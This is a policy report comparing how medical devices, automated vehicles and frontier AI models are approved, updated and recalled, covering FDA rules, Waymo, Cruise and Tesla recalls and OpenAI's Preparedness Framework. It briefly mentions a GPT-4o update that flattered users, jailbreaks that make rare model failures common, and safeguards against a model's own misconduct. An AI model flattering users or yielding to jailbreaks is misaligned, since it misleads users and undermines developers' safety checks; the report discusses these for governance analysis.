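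Removing the lead was dangerous because scar tissue binds an old lead to the vein and the heart, and pulling it free can tear either one. Medtronic advised doctors to leave working leads in place and monitor them. By March 2009 the company had identified 13 deaths in which the lead may have played a part, four of them connected with attempts to remove it. Medtronic also released software that let implanted defibrillators detect electrical signs of a fracture and sound an alarm to warn the patient, but the software could not repair the lead.

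Abbott's pacemakers had a security fault that software could repair. In August 2016 the security company MedSec and an investment firm said that attackers could interfere with heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. A year later the FDA approved an update to the pacemakers' firmware, the software built into a device. Without the update, someone nearby could have used commercially available equipment to change the pacing or drain the battery. The fault affected about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and the FDA knew of no attack that had harmed a patient.

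Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003 percent chance that a pacemaker would lose all function, a 0.023 percent chance that it would lose its settings, and a 0.161 percent chance that it would return to the old firmware. At those rates, updating every patient's pacemaker would have left about 14 with no function, 107 without their settings and 749 on the old firmware. The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, and advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution.

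Doctors had to weigh the risk of each repair against the risk of leaving the fault. For the pacemakers, the repair risk was tiny and the company could estimate it from past updates, but the chance of an attack was unknown. With the Fidelis lead, either repairing the fault or leaving it could kill a patient. A hosted AI model is closer to the pacemakers, while published weights are closer to the lead.

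### Rules that require a product to be repairable

In December 2022 Congress made the ability to patch security flaws a condition of sale for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The requirement, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, applies to all three routes to market. The company must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, including a way to handle flaws that outsiders report. It must also have processes for supplying patches on a regular schedule for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The requirements took effect in March 2023, and since October 2023 the FDA has been prepared to refuse to accept applications that don't meet them.

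Because companies will ship devices with flaws nobody has found, Section 524B requires them to have a means of repair in place at release. This helps only with devices submitted after the law took effect, so older equipment that cannot be patched may stay in hospitals for years.

Retraining an AI model can change the answers it gives, whereas a security patch is meant to leave a device's medical function unchanged. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because this would slow frequent retraining, the FDA lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for developing each change and testing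 it against criteria set beforehand, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. The August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that watches patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model passes the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again, after updating the labelling and telling users. In another version, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this new ability without a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

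So a company needs new permission even for an improvement if the plan did not cover it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the reissued guidance, note that a company must carry out the changes exactly as authorised. In another of the FDA's examples, a company makes a listed change but checks the result against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must submit the change for review. The guidance also suggests that companies consider in advance when they would roll back an update.

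A developer of general AI models could borrow the practice of setting tests and rollback criteria before retraining. Listing planned changes in advance would be harder, since general models often gain unplanned abilities in training.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall can mean withdrawing a device or correcting one that stays in use, for example with new software. Two studies of recalls have examined whether AI devices reach the market with too little evidence.

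Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. About 43 percent of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

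The other study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices by the end of August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

The totals of 182 and 43 differ mainly because Lee and colleagues counted a device once for each of its recalls, while Ren and colleagues counted each recalled device only once. The share of devices recalled was 6.3 percent in Lee's study and 4.8 percent in Ren's. The remaining gap probably comes from different search dates and ways of matching devices to recalls. Ren's team used a list of devices collected earlier for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). The studies' timing figures are also compatible, because several early recalls of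 one device raise the share of recalls in the first year without changing the median per device much.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In the raw figures from Ren and colleagues, companies recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 7.2 percent of those with missing information, compared with 2.6 percent of devices with a study.

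The link looks weaker once Ren and colleagues adjust for other features of the devices. At any given time, devices with missing study information have an estimated 39 percent higher recall rate than devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39). But the 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no link or even a slightly lower rate. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because their rule required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1. They found much stronger evidence that devices combining software with equipment are recalled more often, at 4.45 times the rate of software alone (95 percent credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which may explain part of their result.

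Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher on Lee's study, blames the 510(k) route. He told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because nobody requires them. He suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the company had no public clinical data, no later validation and no proof that the device worked in practice. The deadline would give companies a reason to finish their studies and be easier on small companies than a full trial before launch. It would also leave patients exposed to unproven devices for up to five years, so it suits devices whose errors doctors can catch and correct better than those whose errors cause lasting injury.

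Stricter testing before approval doesn't prevent recalls either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues of 193 high-risk treatment devices that had gone through premarket approval. By July 2025, 35.2 percent had had a serious recall, at a median of 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Few features of the devices or their trials predicted a serious recall. Serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval (40.0 percent, compared with 22.6 percent of the others), perhaps because the agency requires such studies when it has doubts.

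These results are compatible with Lee's. Mooghali's team compared devices that had better and worse trials, whereas Lee's team compared devices that had some clinical testing with those that had none. Testing may remove many early faults and still reveal little about which devices will fail in their third year. Mooghali's team attributed 71.7 percent of the recalls to problems that arose before the device reached the market, such as faulty design, so most of these faults were present at approval but were found only after wider use.

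### Generative AI and the problem of intended use

The FDA has not yet settled how to apply this system to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. In a discussion paper the month before, FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The risks listed in the paper include the unclear limits of a device's intended use and how little a device maker may be able to see of another company's underlying model, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

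According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), one idea in the paper is to judge these devices by competency, much as examiners judge doctors. Doctors are licensed to handle situations that no examiner listed, so a similar test might suit a device that answers open-ended questions. Another idea is to use a file about a general model to support the FDA's reviews of devices that use it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), that file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

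The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA paper's proposal to rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. It also warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools or drive investment abroad. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The rules have not changed so far. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*), though AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

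### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several people have proposed FDA-style approval for AI in general. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, suggested in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a new agency should keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed a fuller version in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Regulators would review the most capable models at several points in their development and use, and developers would bear the burden of proof.

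The comparison is weakest on intended use. The FDA can weigh benefits against risks because the maker of a heart lead says what it is for and which patients should have it. A general AI model might write a poem, advise a patient or search for a security flaw, and no trial can cover all its uses. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised this difficulty in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They added that the harms from advanced AI are deeply uncertain and may spread from one place to another, and that many companies and users share responsibility for them.

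AI models also differ from medical devices in that people deliberately try to make them fail. Nobody is trying to make a lead fracture, so its failure rate in a trial is a fair guide to the rate in use. Attackers search for a model's weaknesses and share them, and one jailbreak can make a rare failure common. Device failures also mostly harm the patients who use the device, one at a time, so limiting a trial to 125 patients limits the damage. Releasing a model to a small group does not limit the damage in the same way if one user could do all the harm.

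Defenders of approval can answer part of this. A regulator can set release requirements for a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, without judging every use of a model. Tutt's proposal covers only certain algorithms, much as the FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices. Reviewing models at several stages, as Stein and Dunlop propose, also helps with dangers that arise before sale. The FDA already does something similar, since a company generally needs its permission before testing a significant-risk device on people. And under the competency idea, a regulator can at least consider products whose uses it can't list.

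AI developers release updated models every few months, so a regulator would probably need a fast route for models that resemble approved ones. For medical AI that route is 510(k), which many devices have used to reach the market without a clinical study. An AI developer could likewise argue that each new model differed only slightly from the last, even as the small differences added up to a dangerous ability. The change control plan would suit updates better, because it requires a new review whenever a model can do something the plan does not cover. That would work only if the developer's tests could reveal the new ability before users did. Carpenter and Ezell also looked to better testing methods to make approval more workable.

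## Automated vehicles: safety standards, release criteria and repair by software update

US car makers don't need a regulator's permission to sell a new model, not even a light review like the 510(k) process for medical devices. Since 1966, manufacturers have certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. In Europe, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Automated driving strains both systems because software does the driving, and its maker can change it every few weeks.

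### Self-certification and type approval

Under self-certification, NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale and investigates complaints and crashes. It can order a recall if a vehicle fails a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that finds such a defect has five working days to tell the agency. Many recalls now consist of a software update sent over a mobile network.

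The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that the standards do not address automated driving systems, so a company can certify a driverless car without showing federal officials that it drives well. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that they met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine how far the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Some states fill part of this gap. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless service and can suspend it.

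European type approval requires vehicles to be approved before they are sold. For automated driving, the main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by data, that the system is acceptably safe. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the manufacturer first judges whether its system is ready for assessment and the authority then decides whether the vehicle may use public roads.

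*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined two sets of approval rules, the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. But Regulation 157 does not tie that baseline to the conditions in which the system will drive. Human drivers crash less per mile on motorways than on city streets, so a motorway system could crash less often than the human average for all roads and still crash more often than human drivers on motorways.

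| | United States | Europe and other users of UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The manufacturer, with state permits in some places | A government authority |
| Evidence on automated driving | No federal standard; companies must report crashes after release | Safety case, tests and an audit of the company's safety management |
| Software updates | No federal permission needed | Certified update process; some changes need new approval |
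| Faults found later | Investigation and recall | Recall, and possible withdrawal of approval |

UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to have an authority certify its software update process, and to renew the certificate at least every three years. Before sending out each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as steering, and if so, get the approval extended. A vehicle that receives updates over the air must have enough power to finish the installation, and must return to the earlier version or another safe state if an update fails. The EU has applied these rules to all new vehicles since July 2024. Like the US law on patching medical devices, they require a manufacturer to have a working way to repair its product before selling it.

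### New rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation covering driverless systems in general, which the rule-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185. The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must use credible tests, including simulation, and that the framework covers monitoring after release. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

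Regulation 185 is probably not yet in force. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would take effect in around a month, but its underlying treaty gives countries six months after notification to object, which points to early 2027. According to the United Nations notice (2026), the regulation will not bind countries that object or choose not to apply it from that date. The United States is not a party to this treaty. The forum adopted a parallel text, described in AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, under another agreement that leaves each country to write the rules into its own law.

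Congress had not passed a law on the safety of automated vehicles by mid-2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal standards, override state laws and allow vehicles without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It would also require manufacturers to develop a safety case, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced in February by only 12 votes to 11, and that Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it. A framework for automated trucks and buses cleared a House committee in May by 62 votes to 2 as part of a transport bill. But in June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether the House would agree on wider rules.

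If the SELF DRIVE Act passed, US companies would have to assemble evidence similar to what European authorities ask for. But because this requirement would be part of a new federal standard, manufacturers would presumably still certify their own compliance.

### Why test driving cannot prove safety

The obvious evidence for a safety case is a long record of safe driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the US policy research organisation RAND calculated how long that record would have to be.

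Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a developer wants to show that its vehicles do no worse, and that they have not yet killed anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The developer needs enough miles that a clean record would have at most a 5 percent chance if the vehicles were really as dangerous as human drivers or worse:

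(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The failure rate per mile, F, is 0.0000000109. For such a small number, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So n, the number of miles the cars must drive without a failure, is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million. This shortcut is called the rule of three, because n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

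The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs during the test, and to about 578 million if two occur. Showing that the vehicles are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. The second row of the table gives the miles needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
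|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 percent better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The exact benchmark makes little difference. Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrived at 291 million miles. Using the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles gives 250 million miles. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, considered the result still current in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) and noted that two pairs of aerospace researchers had reached a similar conclusion almost 25 years before RAND.

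Software updates make the problem worse. The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same software, but a developer would update it many times in 12.5 years, and each substantial change would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

A commercial fleet can collect the miles much faster. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 20 months. Directly proving a claim about deaths is therefore practical only after release, though a developer can learn a good deal about minor crashes beforehand. Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of testing, such as simulation, together with pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They still expected some uncertainty to remain at release.

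### RAND's argument for early release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves asked how many more people would die if the release requirement were strict. They compared releasing automated vehicles that were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths under assumptions the user supplies. These include how fast people adopt automated vehicles, how safe the vehicles are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how the amount of driving and the safety of ordinary cars change. The model doesn't forecast any of these inputs.

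RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, vehicles that are 10 percent safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators hold the vehicles back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of miles driven in 30 years, but by 2070 the vehicles have saved only 580,000 lives.

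Over the long term, early release saved more lives than waiting in every scenario. Over the first 15 years it did so in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting came close only if the vehicles improved quickly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. They assumed that most learning depended on release.

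The model also assumes that someone can tell when a vehicle is 10 percent safer. Demonstrating a 10 percent improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula, so no regulator could use that threshold before release. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to determine whether a vehicle had reached a given level of safety.

The scenarios also leave out the possibility of a crash that turns the public against the technology. Groves told reporters that it might then be "put on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. A freeze of that length soon after an early release would cancel most of the advantage of releasing early, because the second scenario also waits 20 years. A permanent ban would be worse, but early release would still save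 more lives on average if its risk of an immediate, permanent ban was below about 47 percent (1 − 580,000/1,100,000) and waiting carried no such risk. Few people would have put the risk that high, but the figure depends on two scenarios with invented inputs. Kalra thought the right time for release was probably when the vehicles were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

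Averages can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet could kill fewer people overall but more pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a lower total of harm is only a starting point for judging whether the vehicles are safe enough.

### Waymo's release criteria

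*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, sets out twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a version of its driving system is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them before any major advance, including safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicles, so one driving system goes through many release decisions. The table covers most of the criteria.

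| Subject | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| Hazards | Whether engineers have traced the hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above a target level of risk |
| Cyberattack | How feasible an attack would be, how much damage it could do, and what the company has done about serious weaknesses |
| Requirements | Whether the system passes an explicit test for each requirement |
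| Avoiding collisions | How it handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted crashes | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Blocking traffic | How often the vehicle stops improperly, gets stranded or slows others down |
| Traffic rules | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of compliance on the road or in simulation |
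| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Performance close to them, including a review of individual incidents |
| Severe injuries | Performance in situations that could badly hurt someone, and how often engineers still discover new ones |

The last item is a practical way to gauge unknown faults. If each month of testing still turns up new kinds of dangerous situation, many others probably remain. If discoveries become rare, the company has some reason to think it has found most of them, provided it has kept looking in new places.

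A failed test does not automatically block a release at Waymo. When a requirement has no passing test, the company assesses the resulting risk and tracks anything above "Very Low" in its risk management process. Reviewers weigh the results of all the methods together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine them into a single number for such a complex system. Reviewers also check whether the new version's predicted crash record is worse than those of earlier versions.

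The decision passes through several levels of Waymo's staff, including a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board. This makes the line of responsibility clear, but the judgement is still the company's own. Favarò and colleagues did not publish the pass marks, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but can't tell whether a given version should have passed. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a set of interviews across several companies, found no generally effective way to decide when a system was safe enough, even with plenty of test data.

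After release, Waymo compares the vehicles' performance with the predictions used to approve them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this monitoring as part of the process.

### Waymo's record on the road

By September 2025, Waymo's vehicles had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company's published data showed about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, and about 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers estimated an 85 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. Waymo chose the benchmarks, but companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the crash count.

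This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, as the rule of three predicts for 127 million miles. A small early release also seems to have provided much of the learning that RAND's Kalra and Groves assumed would need wide use. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo far exceeded a 10 percent improvement with a tiny share of the country's traffic.

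The same vehicles have repeatedly made mistakes that a learner driver would know to avoid. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo had finished installing a fix on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

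Closed freeway lanes have caused a similar problem. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several drove into freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November, California barred the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". State officials said that three had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed lanes and one over intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

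Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 cases of vehicles entering closed lanes and wrote that the vehicles would stay off freeways for the time being. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the fault.

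Waymo can send new software to every vehicle quickly, but the school bus and freeway cases suggest that finding a working fix takes much longer. Keeping the vehicles off freeways is a cruder remedy but removes the danger immediately. This is like switching off one feature of an AI product while developers work on the model.

### Cruise: a five-week repair and the end of a service

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the vehicle out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

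Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. Here that safeguard caused a large part of the harm, because it relied on the software having correctly identified what had just happened. A human driver who had hit someone would probably have got out and looked.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without pointing out what it showed. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

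Cruise repaired the software fairly quickly. On 7 November, five weeks after the crash, it recalled 950 vehicles for an update that would keep them still after a similar collision. But the company didn't recover. Its chief executive resigned that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, GM stopped funding it and moved the technical work into driver assistance. GM now plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on highways.

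RAND's model left out this kind of crash. The crash damaged public trust, but mostly trust in Cruise. Waymo continued to expand, which suggests that regulators and passengers can tell companies apart, at least when one of them has hidden something.

### Tesla: a repair that may not have worked

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. Its safety therefore depends on keeping the driver's attention on a task the car usually does well.

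NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it had crashed into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, checked the driver's attention more strictly, and could suspend a driver's use of automatic steering after repeated lapses. Tesla began sending out the update within days, but the investigation had taken more than two years.

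In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It immediately opened a recall query into whether the update was adequate. Teslas with the new software had continued to crash, and Tesla had made part of the remedy optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The following month NHTSA cited 20 crashes in updated vehicles. To judge the update, the agency would need to compare crash rates before and after it, since an update could prevent many crashes and still leave some.

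The query was still open in October 2025. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed that separate investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. In January 2026, after California found the name Autopilot misleading, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States, but cars already on the road kept it.

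### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Vehicle regulators know how many deaths and injuries human drivers cause per mile, a baseline that AI developers mostly lack. A company can therefore say how much better or worse its system is than a human driver. For a chatbot that discusses medicine or a user's state of mind, nobody has comparable figures on what happens when people ask a friend or use a search engine instead. A developer can still set an absolute limit on failures, but will find it harder to judge whether that limit is too strict.

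Harm from a vehicle is also mostly local. Thousands of robotaxis may share a software fault, but each crash hurts the people nearby, and officials can stop the fleet after the first few crashes. This makes RAND's argument for early release much stronger for cars, or for ordinary errors by a chatbot, than for a model that could help one user make a weapon.

The rule of three works only if future use resembles the test. If an AI model handled three million representative conversations without a dangerous answer, its developer could be 95 percent confident that ordinary users would get one in no more than about one conversation in a million. But that limit would not apply to someone searching for a jailbreak. People also attack robotaxis, and in 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled some by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Such attacks are rare enough, though, that the vehicles' record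 among ordinary road users is a good guide to their later safety.

NHTSA checks whether a repair worked separately from whether it was delivered, and keeps counting incidents after the update. AI developers could adopt this practice for any type of harm. After patching a model, they could keep measuring the same failure in real use and restrict the affected feature until the failure rate has fallen.

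## What AI labs' written policies require before release

AI developers have mostly written their own release requirements. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Each company picks a few extreme harms, sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance) and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold.

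The companies' policies have since diverged. OpenAI still has rules that can block a launch, while Anthropic has replaced its duty to pause with public reports on risk. The EU now expects developers to determine that a model's risks are acceptable before they put it on the market.

### The harms OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk from it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure how close a model is to enabling it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.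 People must also either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

The last criterion resembles Arrow and Fisher's concern with irreversible choices. OpenAI keeps its strictest rules for harms that would leave no time to learn and repair, and relies on other policies and monitoring for other harms.

Three capabilities meet the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Capability | High | Critical |
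|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
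| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High for biology needs security against theft, and it needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model that reaches High for cyberattack also needs safeguards against its own misconduct before large-scale use inside OpenAI. A model that reaches High only for self-improvement needs just the security against theft. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

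The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the remedies require action by society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. His objection has some merit, since slow harms can be hard to notice. Ten days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it later made such behaviour a reason to block a launch.

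### How OpenAI decides

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of the tracked capabilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It gives this version the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside testing, before it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

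If a model has crossed a capability threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group reviewing the report can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access.

The group that reviews the safety evidence at OpenAI cannot veto a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The reviewers therefore depend on the person who wants to launch, and the only internal check on that person is the board, which may act after the decision.

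The process covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as changes that make an earlier report unreliable, such as publishing a model's weights. Incremental updates are covered only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so an update that changes a model's manner but not its abilities would normally not be reviewed this way.

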